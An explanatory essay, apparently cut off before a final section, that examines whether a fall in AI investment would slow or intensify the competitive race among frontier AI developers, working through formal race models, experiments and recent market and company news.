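# Whether an AI investment bust would ease race dynamics among frontier developers

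## What an AI investment bust is and how it could reach the race

An AI investment bust is a large and lasting fall in the money available for building artificial intelligence. A handful of companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year competing to build the most capable AI systems, and many people who study AI safety think the competition makes those companies less careful. If money drives the race, a shortage of it might ease the competition. It might also intensify it, because a company at risk of failing has reasons to hurry.

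A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability in the world, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. California law instead defines the term with a fixed cut-off. According to the National Law Review's summary, it covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The first definition suits the question of racing better because it depends on who is near the front.

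Race dynamics are the way each developer's speed and caution respond to those of its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple formal model of them. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team's score is its skill minus the level of precaution it chooses, and the highest score wins. A team can therefore improve its chances by dropping some precautions, but its rivals can do the same, and the teams may end up taking far fewer precautions than they would have agreed on together. In a real company, this corner-cutting means devoting less time, money or computing power to safety in order to arrive sooner. Governments sometimes reason about each other in the same way. In September 2026, when developers were asking for someone to slow them down, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said "You can't, because the Chinese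 won't pause", as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Safety precautions can slow a developer down. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next Claude model from November to January. It wanted time to tighten security and improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help improve later ones, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. A rival that skips steps like these to get ahead is cutting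 corners. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "commercial competition driving a race to the bottom is very real", though he also thinks a careful company can raise its competitors' standards by example.

How hard developers race depends partly on what they stand to win. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) distinguishes the continuing stake from the prize. The continuing stake is what every developer keeps if no disaster occurs, even if it loses the race. The prize is what the winner gains on top of that. In Gan's main example, the prize is three times the continuing stake, so the winner gets four units and each loser gets one. Contest sensitivity is how strongly a head start raises a developer's chance of winning the prize. At the value Gan uses, a developer one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55 percent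 of the time, compared with a third when all three are level.

A catastrophe would wipe out everyone's stake, so each developer has some reason to be careful, but none accounts for the loss its own haste inflicts on the others. In Gan's calculation, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule, a single limit on development that binds all of them. Gan borrowed the 18-month figure from a published scenario as an assumption and chose the contest sensitivity to fit it, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

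### Three events that people call a bust

People use "bust" for three events that do not have to happen together. Share prices can fall. Developers can lose the ability to raise money on acceptable terms, whether by selling shares or borrowing. Companies can also cut their spending on chips and data centres and keep it low for years.

Falls in share prices are common. *AI stocks could crash* (Todd, 2024) notes that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 60 percent of its value in 2022 and more than half in both 2018 and 2020. AI investment still grew to its present size. In 2026 the Nasdaq, an American share index heavy in technology companies, had its worst July in 20 years. Technology shares had recovered most of the loss by the second week of August, according to *Tech stock sell-off tests AI hype* (Subhani, 2026).

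A fall in share prices can have little effect on a company because investors mostly buy shares from one another, so the company's bank balance stays the same. The fall starts to hurt when the company wants to sell new shares, or when lenders take it as a warning. A company that pays for its data centres out of advertising or software sales can keep building. Replying to a reader of the essay, Todd said that the revenues of the hyperscalers, the giant companies that run most of the world's data centres, do not swing much with the business cycle, so AI shares could crash without AI investment falling far.

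Todd added that the argument had been stronger when he first made it, because borrowing now pays for more of the building. A company that must borrow to build depends on lenders' willingness to lend. Company accounts support his concern. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that five companies planned up to $828 billion of capital spending in 2026, and that four of them spent more in the third quarter than their operations brought in.

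AI companies can nonetheless raise money while share prices fall. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November 2026, according to ABC News, during an autumn fall in AI stocks that Oreskovic (2026) had described two weeks earlier in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*. AI companies' shares also don't all fall at once. On one day in September, Nvidia fell more than 3 percent while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, attributed the split to investors separating companies that need endless AI spending from companies that could profit by cutting it. If that is right, a deep cut in spending could even push some share prices up.

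A cut in spending would also take time to reach the laboratories. Developers would still have their installed chips, and builders would finish many of the data centres already under construction. Todd guessed that the effects of a cut might only show after a couple of years, by which time new advances might have brought investors back. An investment bust is therefore a lasting period in which developers either cannot raise money or stop spending it, rather than just a fall in share prices.

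### Five channels from a bust to the race

A shortage of money can affect the race only by changing something that developers respond to. It could change how many rivals there are, how large the prize is, how much money each developer has, how close each is to insolvency, and how far apart the leaders are.

Most people would expect a bust to help by reducing the number of rivals. Todd thought that startups without revenue could find it hard to raise money and fail, and Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) contains a similar forecast for startups that sell to consumers. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, extra teams raise the danger in most settings, but they make a disaster less likely when each team knows only its own skill and skill counts for much more than risk-taking. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and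 Existential Risk*, found that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety towards speed. These models don't specify which companies a bust would remove. If it ruined only startups that were never near the frontier, the number of frontier developers would not change.

A smaller prize should also ease the race. Investors who pay less for AI shares usually expect less profit from AI, and a developer that agrees with them sees less to gain from winning, so it has less reason to cut corners. But in Gan's model the incentive to race depends on the prize relative to the continuing stake, so a bust that halved both would leave that incentive unchanged. A bust might also have little effect on developers who think the market is wrong and still expect the winner to hold a technology that transforms the world economy.

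The effect of each developer's funding is harder to predict. Less money buys fewer chips and researchers, so almost everyone expects it to slow development, but safety work costs money too. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more money per firm always brings forward the expected arrival of artificial general intelligence, which is AI able to do a wide range of intellectual work at or above the human level. Whether more money makes that system safer or more dangerous depends on the number of firms. When there are few, extra money can make the outcome safer because it lets them work on safety as well as capability, as Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school. Taking money away from a small group of developers could therefore delay the system but make it more dangerous.

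How close a developer is to insolvency depends on its debts as well as its money, so a large company with heavy debts can be closer to insolvency than a small one with none. Survival pressure is the incentive to take risks that comes from being close to running out of money. People usually expect it to make developers less careful. If a company needs the revenue from one release to survive into next year, it can easily put off a safety problem that might surface in three years. Economists also describe risk-shifting, which means taking a gamble whose gains go to the owners and whose losses fall on lenders or others. With AI, those others could include many people who never dealt with the company. These incentives apply to developers that are struggling but still in business. A developer that fails stops racing, unless a rival buys its models and hires its staff.

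The last channel is how close the leaders are to one another. In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, when every team knows every other team's skill, the leader's level of precaution equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between them. Enmity runs from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 gives a precaution level of 0.3 and therefore a 70 percent chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 allows full precautions. In the model, then, a wide gap at the top is safer. A bust could widen the gap by crippling the runner-up, or narrow it by stopping the leader's spending while cheaper followers catch up. Chatham House worries about the second outcome for the United States and China.

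A wide gap between developers may not make all of them more cautious, either. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), people raced in pairs, choosing each round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps that raised their own risk of a setback. Players who were ahead tended to choose the unsafe move less often, and those who were behind tended to choose it more often. The evidence is thin because the result came from an exploratory analysis after the planned hypotheses had failed, and the effect of position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of that analysis. If the result holds, though, a bust that leaves one developer far ahead would also give the others a reason to take more risks.

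### What "easing" could mean

Easing the race could mean slower development, a larger share of effort going to safety, or lower disaster risk (the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe caused by AI). A bust can improve one of these and worsen another.

Slower development helps if people use the extra time to learn how to make AI safe. In Gan's model, delay reduces danger because safety knowledge builds up each month and protects every later system. When Gan removes that learning from the model, each month of delay only adds another month of exposure to the systems already in use, which makes a catastrophe more likely. A bust that closed safety teams along with everything else would come close to that case.

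A developer can devote a larger share of its computing power to safety and still do less safety work. If a bust halves its computing power and it raises safety's share from 5 to 8 percent, it does a fifth less safety work than before. The share can also rise while the race speeds up. When Gan made every developer in the model spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, the developers raised the share they spent on capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The probability of catastrophe still fell, from 75 to 53.6 percent. Whether the race eased therefore depends on whether easing is measured by speed or by risk.

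Disaster risk depends on the chance that someone builds the AI system the developers are after and on the conditional disaster risk, which is the probability of disaster if the system is built. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a bust there is an 80 percent chance that someone builds the system within ten years and a 10 percent conditional disaster risk. The risk over the decade is 8 percent. Now suppose a bust cuts the chance of building it to 50 percent but leaves the developers so short of money that the conditional risk rises to 14 percent. The risk over the decade falls to 7 percent. But if the same companies, still short of money, build the system in the eleventh year, the bust will have delayed the danger while raising the conditional risk from 10 to 14 percent.

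Some people expect a bust to ease the race, because it would remove rivals and reduce what they are competing for. Others expect it to make the race riskier, because the surviving companies would have less to spend on safety and more reason to take risks. A third group expects little change, because the leading companies would keep most of the money they need. Leicht predicts in *Bubble Politics* that many shallow investments would be withdrawn while the core investments in AI progress stayed intact.

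## Why fewer rivals could ease the race

A developer that slows down to make a system safer gives its rivals time to overtake it. That risk is smaller with fewer rivals, and a developer with none could take as long as it liked. If a bust drove most frontier developers out of business, the survivors could be more careful without any government having to pass a law.

When one competitor improves its chance of winning, it lowers everyone else's, and it has no reason to take their loss into account. Competitors therefore put more into winning than would be best for them as a group, as the AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe explained in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) to leave it worse off. Dziuda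 told UChicago Harris that they do so "because other firms are racing." Gan also finds that, under some conditions, each developer races harder when there are more developers.

People who write about an AI crash from a safety point of view mostly hope for benefits other than fewer rivals. Remmelt (2025), in *Preparing for an AI Market Crash*, gathers posts arguing that a crash would be a good time to restrict AI companies. One of them, *We’re not prepared for an AI market crash*, predicts that executives who are distracted and short of funds would struggle to resist organised efforts to restrict them. This is a claim about political influence, and Remmelt added in the discussion that a crash alone would not be enough to deter the companies. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* expects more time to prepare for AGI because it assumes that large language models, the technology behind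 chatbots, do not lead to AGI. Neither post argues that a crash would help by leaving fewer rivals.

Armstrong and colleagues come closest to recommending consolidation, though they were not writing about a bust. They suggest encouraging groups to merge as the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. Their model also shows how much the number of teams could matter and under what conditions it has no effect.

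### The number of teams

In a race between n teams, each team's score is its skill, or capability (c), minus its safety level (s), which runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity.

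Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. A larger μ makes skill matter more relative to recklessness. When μ is 1, a team with no skill that takes no precautions can match a team with the highest possible skill that takes every precaution. When μ is 5, dropping every precaution makes up for only a fifth of the possible range of skill.

In the first case, no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this described AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build. Because the teams are equally ignorant, they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

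Now suppose that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Beating a rival is worth s × e to it, because success happens with probability s and is worth e more when it is the team's own. The benefit of cutting the corner is therefore εse/μ. The cost arises if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, because its AI is then ε more likely to cause a disaster. That cost is ε/n. The teams stop cutting corners when the two are equal:

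se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

The disaster risk is 1 − μ/(en) when μ is below en. When μ is at least en, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero.

An extra rival affects this calculation only by making each team less likely to win, which gives each team less reason to worry about whether its own AI would be safe. With enmity (e) and μ both at 1, the disaster risk is 80 percent for five teams, 67 percent for three and 50 percent for two. If enmity is only 0.5, the risks are 60 percent, 33 percent and zero, so going from three teams to two eliminates the risk in the model.

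These percentages are high because μ = 1 describes a technology for which recklessness is a very good substitute for skill. They are useful for comparing races, not for estimating the real danger from AI. But if frontier developers resembled these teams, a bust that cut their number from five to two would make the race much safer.

### What the teams know

A real developer knows something about its own abilities. When each team knows its own skill x but not the other teams' skills, its safety level is x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1. Skilled teams can be careful because they will probably win anyway. The disaster risk is 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] when μ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ] when μ is larger.

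In the third case, every team knows every other team's skill, and the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, again up to a maximum of 1. The most skilled team always wins. The last row of each half of the table shows the risks, averaged over all the leads that random skills could produce.

| Setting | What teams know | Five teams | Three teams | Two teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | Nobody's skill | 80% | 67% | 50% |
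| | Their own skill | 83% | 75% | 67% |
| | Everyone's skill | 83% | 75% | 67% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 5 | Nobody's skill | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Their own skill | 1.3% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| | Everyone's skill | 21.9% | 14.0% | 9.7% |

One row counts against the idea that a bust would help. Two teams are more than twice as dangerous as five when skill matters a lot, enmity is moderate and each team knows only its own skill.

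In this setting, disaster is less likely with five teams than with two because only less skilled teams cut corners, and the winner is less likely to be one of them. With two teams, a team cuts corners if its skill is below 1.5 out of a possible 5. The winner's skill is that low only if both teams' skills are, which happens 9 percent of the time. The winner's AI then causes a disaster in a third of those cases, for an overall risk of 3.0 percent. With five teams, the pressure is greater, so a team cuts corners if its skill is below 3. But the winner's skill is below 3 only if all five teams' skills are, which happens 7.8 percent of the time. Even then, the best of the five tends to be near the top of that range, so a disaster follows in only a sixth of those cases, for an overall risk of 1.3 percent.

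In this setting, more rivals therefore push each team to cut more corners, but also make it less likely that the winner is a team that needed to cut them. Which effect is stronger depends on how many teams there are already. At the same values of e and μ, the formula gives a risk of 17.4 percent for ten teams and its lowest risk, 1.25 percent, for four. A fall from ten teams to five would make the race much safer, and a further fall from five to two would undo a little of that gain.

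### Which team leaves

Armstrong and colleagues compare races that begin with different numbers of random teams. A bust would instead remove particular teams from a race already under way, and the result depends heavily on which teams leave.

Suppose that everyone's skill is public, five teams have skills of 4.0, 3.8, 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and enmity is 0.5. The leader is 0.2 ahead, so its safety level is 0.4 and the disaster risk is 60 percent. If a bust ruins the three weakest teams, the leader is still 0.2 ahead and the risk is still 60 percent. If it ruins the runner-up instead, the lead grows to 2.0 and the risk falls to zero. The risk would also fall to zero if the bust ruined the leader, because the former runner-up would then be 1.8 ahead of the next team.

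When teams know each other's capabilities, a race among five teams with randomly assigned capabilities is more dangerous than a race between two only because the top two of five tend to be closer together. The weaker teams add no danger themselves, so the gap between the United States and China, which worries Chatham House, could matter more to the race than the failure of any number of small companies.

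The same can happen without public information. Armstrong and colleagues do not work out what happens in the other cases if the weakest teams leave, but the answer follows from their assumptions. Suppose that the three weakest teams fail in the earlier five-team example, where e = 1, μ = 1 and no team knows its own skill. If the two survivors understand that they are the best two of the five, the risk stays at 80 percent rather than falling to 50 percent.

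Two changes cancel out. Each survivor's chance of winning has risen from a fifth to a half, so it stands to lose two and a half times as much by cutting corners. But the best two of five teams are usually closer in skill than two random teams, so a small cut in safety is more likely to decide the race and raises a survivor's chance of winning by two and a half times as much as before. The changes also cancel out when each team knows its own skill, and the risk in the second setting then stays at 1.3 percent instead of rising to 3.0. So neither the reversal in the table nor the fall from 80 percent to 50 applies to a bust that removes only the weakest teams.

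If the survivors did not realise that the teams that failed were the weakest, they would treat each other as random opponents, and each would choose the safety level for a two-team race. In the first setting, that would bring the risk down to 50 percent. But frontier developers seem unlikely to make this mistake, since they can compare their models after each release.

A company's skill can stay in the race after the company fails, and who takes over a close rival's staff and assets can matter as much as the failure itself. A commenter on *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* expected survivors such as Google to have their pick of the failed companies' researchers and nearly finished data-centre sites. In the example with public skills, suppose the runner-up fails and the third team hires enough of its staff to raise its skill from 2.0 to 3.8. The risk returns to 60 percent, even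 with one team fewer. If the leader hires them instead, its lead grows and the race stays safe.

A crash could even bring in new competitors. Remmelt worried that the remaining research teams would have plenty of cheap computing power and, with less pressure to release products, might invent more efficient kinds of AI. If one of those teams caught up with the leader, it would take the place of a rival lost in the crash.

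### Why cheaper shares do not reduce enmity

A bust could make AI companies worth less without reducing enmity, because enmity, e, is a ratio in the model. It measures how much worse it is for a team if a rival succeeds than if it succeeds itself, as a share of the difference between its own success and a disaster. This equals the prize divided by the sum of the prize and the continuing stake. In Gan's main example e is 0.75, and it stays at 0.75 if a bust halves both the prize and the stake.

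Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, distinguish two reasons why enmity might be high. The competitors may already be rivals, as the United States and Germany were during the race for the atomic bomb, or the technology may be so powerful that losing would be very harmful. They do not expect countries to cut many corners over a new fighter jet or tank, even against a bitter rival, because the loser would be only slightly worse off than the winner. A general fall in share prices does not in itself change the rivalry or the power of the technology. It would reduce enmity only if it changed what developers think AI can do, or how well they expect to fare if a rival succeeds.

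A bust could also raise the enmity between the remaining teams. A profitable company that loses the race still has a business, but one that would go bankrupt if it lost would have almost nothing left, so its enmity is close to 1 even if it bears nobody any ill will. Suppose that μ is 1, no team knows its skill, and a bust reduces three teams with an enmity of 0.5 to two with an enmity of 1. Enmity times the number of teams, en, rises from 1.5 to 2, and the disaster risk rises from 33 percent to 50 percent.

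The model is too simple to show much more about how a company's finances affect its choices. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, it sets every firm's payoff after a disaster to zero, and so assumes that a disaster affects all firms equally. A company with large profits to lose might weigh the risk of disaster differently from one already facing ruin.

### Luck, and what rivals know about each other

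In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score wins every time. Research is less predictable than that. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of the model but limit it to two competitors, which they describe as states, and add luck. A competitor with a score of k₁ beats one with a score of k₂ with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718, and not enmity. The number m is the contest sensitivity, which they call decisiveness. When m is 0, the winner is random. When m is 6, a competitor whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65 percent of the time. As m grows without limit, the higher score always wins and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

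More luck generally makes the race safer. If dropping precautions barely improves the chance of winning, competitors have little reason to drop them, and as m approaches 0 both sides take full precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that m is low early in a technology's development and rises as people learn which steps lead to success. In their example, the atomic bomb, estimates around 1940 of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results in open journals. By 1942 the Americans could forecast how long the work would take, and they spent enormous sums to finish it quickly.

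Developers' beliefs about m matter as much as its true value. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could needlessly increase the danger. A bust could therefore help even if no developer failed. If it persuaded developers that the route to more powerful AI was less certain than they had thought, each would see less to gain from a small head start. But investors can lose confidence in AI profits while researchers remain just as sure about the technology, and then their estimate of m would not change.

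Knowing more about a rival can raise or lower the danger. If two competitors discover that they are far apart, both can relax, but if they discover that they are nearly level, both have a strong reason to cut corners. In the main example given by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, when m is above 6 it is more dangerous for both sides to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own, and when m is below 6 it is safer.

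Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with two Cold War races. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles without showing proof. The US Air Force believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly to catch up. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. Secrecy had made the race worse. The launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 shows that openness can also do this when rivals are close in capability. The launch was public, and the United States rushed its own satellite into orbit four months later. Because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, the cases show that it can describe real races but do little to test it.

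So a bust that cuts five companies to two would not automatically make the race safer. In the model, the two survivors are in the most dangerous position if they are nearly level, know it, and believe that a small lead will decide the outcome. They are in one of the safest positions if both know that one is clearly ahead.

The weaker developers also matter. In the limiting case where the higher score always wins, the weaker competitor's safety level is 1 − e times the leader's, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0.9, it takes a tenth of the leader's precautions. Its low safety level does no harm in this case only because the weaker competitor never wins, but it sometimes wins when luck also affects the outcome.

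A developer can also cause a disaster without winning the race. In another version of the model, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety level affect the outcome as well as the winner's. This makes the race more dangerous, because each side's precautions slow only that side but benefit both. When neither side knows its own capability, enmity is 0.9 and both sides' safety counts equally, each side's safety level is 55 percent of what it would be if only the winner's counted. AI looks more like this version than the original, since several companies run powerful systems at the same time. A bust that closed a careless company in third place could therefore reduce the danger even if the leader's behavior did not change.

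Other models differ on whether a wide lead is safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed* studies when states start using a risky technology before they have learned how to limit its dangers. If the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is not very capable, the one behind holds off on using the technology unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the work, a larger gap goes with less risk when hostility is low but more risk when it is high. A bust that left one company far ahead of a very hostile rival might then be worse than one that left them level.

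Evenly matched competitors do not always rush, either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes two firms that earn profits continuously and can change their speed at any time. A disaster would end the profits of both. The model allows an outcome in which two evenly matched firms both pause while their capabilities are only a little above what safety research can handle, and race once they are far above it. This differs from the result of Armstrong and colleagues because there is no single finish line, so each firm has continuing profits to protect and can react to what the other does. The model also allows unrestrained racing, even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can. How far capabilities exceed what safety research can handle when a bust arrives could therefore matter as much as the number of survivors, because two evenly matched firms are more likely to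 pause while that gap is small.

People seem to react to a rival's last move as well as to its position. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players' choices depended partly on what their opponent had done in the previous round. A developer with one rival left has only one company to watch, but may still rush if that company does.

### Launching early and waiting to learn

In the models so far, a developer gives up safety to arrive first. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, ask the narrower question of when a company will release an AI system that might be unsafe. They model one firm and two firms separately, so putting the same numbers into both models shows the effect of losing a rival.

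A firm can launch its system in the first of two periods, or spend that period testing and decide in the second whether to launch. A safe system earns a profit of 1 in each period if the firm has the market to itself. An unsafe one causes harm, costs the firm a liability payment, and comes off the market at the end of the period. If one of two firms launches first and its system proves safe, that firm keeps more than half of the market when the other enters.

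Suppose the system has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe, the liability payment is 1, and testing always reveals whether it is safe. If a firm with no rival launches at once, it expects to lose 0.10 in the first period (0.45 minus 0.55) and earn 0.45 in the second, for a total of 0.35. If it tests first, it avoids the loss and expects 0.45, so it waits.

We can extend the example to include an identical rival by assuming that the two systems are so similar that they are either both safe or both unsafe, and that a firm launching first keeps 80 percent of the market. If both firms wait, each expects 0.225. If only one launches, it expects 0.26 and the other expects 0.09. The second firm can raise this to 0.175 by launching too. Both therefore launch an untested system that is more likely than not to be unsafe, and each expects less than if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a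 race to the bottom. If a bust removed either firm, the other would go back to testing.

The incentive to rush is stronger when the first firm to launch keeps a larger share of the market. With perfect testing, it is also stronger when the two systems are more alike, because both are then more likely to be safe, which would leave the firms sharing the market later. In the example, if the first firm's share is lowered from 80 percent to 70 percent, each firm waits if it expects the other to wait and launches if it expects the other to launch. Choi and colleagues call the outcome in which both launch a race driven by fear of missing out. In that situation, a bust might ease the race without removing either firm if it led each to expect more patience from the other.

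Competition can also make firms wait longer. When testing is unreliable and two firms have similar systems, the best way for a firm to find out whether its system is safe is to watch the other launch, so each would like the other to go first. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the systems are unsafe, tests catch 60 percent of unsafe systems, and the first firm to launch keeps only 51 percent of the market. Launching alone is then worth 0.004 to a firm, while waiting is worth 0.008 if the other also waits, so neither launches. Removing the rival would bring the launch forward, because a single firm gets 0.20 from launching immediately and only 0.16 from testing first. It bears the same loss if the launch fails, but if the system is safe, it does not share the market with a firm that waited to see the result.

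This second example depends on quite special conditions. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect a large advantage from being first in AI: users provide data that improves a model, better models help programmers build the next ones, and people who have set up an AI system to suit their work find it hard to switch. The larger that advantage, the more likely competition is to make firms rush. The example also relies on the firm being able to withdraw an unsafe system after one period. If the harm could not be stopped, a firm would gain nothing by launching to learn about it, and the firm with no rival would test first here as well.

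## Why a smaller prize could ease the race

Even if every frontier developer survived a bust, the race could ease because they would have less to win. But a fall in the value of AI companies could reduce what the winner gets, what the losers keep, or both, and only some of these changes would encourage caution. The original size of the prize also matters, because a prize far larger than anything else a company could earn would still be far larger after losing half its value.

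### The prize and the income along the way

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between two teams that must complete W steps to build a dominant AI system. In each round, a team chooses whether to take safety precautions. Taking them costs c and moves the team one step forward, while skipping them costs nothing and moves it s steps, where s is more than 1. The teams also split an income, b, in every round from the AI products they already sell, in proportion to their speed. Whoever finishes first wins the prize, B, and teams that finish together share it. Teams that skip precautions risk a setback that wipes out everything they have gained. The probability of a setback is p for a team that never takes precautions and p/2 for a team that skips them half the time.

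Han and colleagues do not assume that teams work out the best strategy. They simulate a population of 100 teams that tend to copy whoever is doing better. Some teams always take precautions, some never do, and some begin safely and then repeat their opponent's last move. When the prize is far larger than the income, unsafe play spreads through the population if

p < 1 − 1/(3s).

The formula comes from comparing average winnings per round. A safe team wins B/2W per round against another safe team, because they share the prize, and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team finishes s times as fast, so if it avoids a setback, it wins sB/W against a safe team and sB/2W against another unsafe one. Adding the two match-ups gives B/2W for safe play and (1 − p) × 3sB/2W for unsafe play. These totals are equal when p is 1 − 1/(3s).

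If unsafe teams are one and a half times as fast as safe ones, unsafe play spreads whenever the risk of a setback is below 78 percent. But when the risk is above 33 percent, teams would earn more on average if they all played safe. Between 33 and 78 percent, they end up in a race that leaves them all worse off. With five teams in each race instead of two, the upper limit rises to 94 percent, because a group of five is more likely to include an unsafe team that wins.

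The size of the prize, B, does not appear in the formula because it multiplies the winnings of safe and unsafe teams alike and cancels out. A smaller prize can therefore make teams more careful only if it becomes small enough for the income they earn during the race to matter.

Han and colleagues' main example has a prize of 10,000, an income of 4 per round, a safety cost of 1 and a race of 100 rounds, so the prize is worth 100 per round, or 25 times the income. If an unsafe team has a 10 percent chance in each round of being found out and losing that round's income, their general formula puts the limit for unsafe play against teams that always play safe at 77.4 percent. Halving the prize lowers the limit only to 77.0 percent. Cutting the prize per round from 100 to 1 lowers it to 63 percent, and a negligible prize lowers it to 56 percent. Against teams that copy their opponent's last move,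 the limit is 25 percent instead of 77.

Because these calculations divide the prize, B, by the number of rounds, W, doubling the rounds has almost the same effect as halving the prize. A bust that delays the finish therefore weakens the incentive to race even if the winner would eventually gain just as much. A company that expects to need twenty years to build AGI depends on its present customers for income in the meantime, while one that expects to build it next year can neglect them. The delay would have to be long, though, since going from 100 rounds to 200 again lowers the limit only to 77.0 percent.

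A bust could also reduce the income teams earn from their products during the race. If it halved the prize, this income and the cost of precautions, the teams' incentives would not change. If it halved the income but not the cost of precautions, two safe teams would each spend their whole share of the income on safety, leaving no profit. In a very long race, unsafe teams would then displace teams that always play safe, whatever the risk of a setback.

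In the main version of the model, a setback hurts only the team that took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt its rivals. Han and colleagues also modeled setbacks that hurt rivals. This made little difference in short races but encouraged unsafe play in long ones, since playing safe no longer protects a team. A longer race therefore helps less with the most serious risks. In the example, lengthening the race lowers the limit against always-safe teams from 78 percent to 70 when setbacks also hurt rivals, compared with a drop from 77 to 56 in the main version.

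There is little evidence on whether real competitors behave like this. Fernández Domingos and Han had people play a version of the game, but kept the prize fixed and varied only the maximum risk of a setback (10, 60 or 90 percent). People often chose the unsafe move even at 90 percent, and the difference between 60 and 90 percent was not statistically significant. In the simulated population, unsafe play should give way to safe play at a maximum risk of around 78 percent. The comparison is rough because the experiment had different payoffs and a random ending, but it gives some reason to think people respond less sharply to payoffs than simulated teams do, so they might also respond less to a smaller prize.

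Who competes with whom also matters. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) ran the same game on networks in which a few teams had many competitors and most had only a few. Unsafe play became less common in almost all the settings they tried. Such networks could describe the wider AI industry, but the few companies at the frontier all compete with one another, which is closer to the original model.

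### Sharing the winner's gains

A windfall clause is a promise by AI developers to give away a large part of any extremely large profits they make from AI. It directly reduces the winner's advantage, so it shows how a smaller prize could affect the race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds this promise to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. In that model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, which is how bad a rival's success is for a team compared with a disaster.

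Suppose that the winner gives a share τ of its gains to good causes. The companies value these donations less than their own profits but more than nothing. Let d measure how bad it is for a company when the money goes to good causes, from 0 (as good as keeping it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If e is the original enmity, the companies behave as if enmity were

e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

Enmity falls because the winner and the losers benefit equally from the donations, so they compete only for what the winner keeps. In the earlier example of a leader that is 0.2 ahead when enmity is 0.5, the safety level is 0.4 and the disaster risk is 60 percent. If the companies pledge half of the winner's gains and d is 0.4, effective enmity falls to about 0.31, the safety level rises to 0.64 and the risk falls to 36 percent. A pledge of 71 percent brings full safety. It also raises the leader's expected payoff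 from 0.4 to 0.71, because the leader is now certain to receive the prize, even though it gives part of it away.

The pledge also makes the outcome less valuable to the companies overall, since they would rather keep the money. This loss multiplies the winner's and losers' payoffs by the same factor, 1 − τd, so it doesn't affect how careful anyone is. All the extra safety comes from the narrower relative gap between winning and losing. Unlike donations, a bust gives the losers nothing, so it can narrow that gap only by taking a larger share of the winner's payoff than of the losers'.

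### The hurdle for one more month of delay

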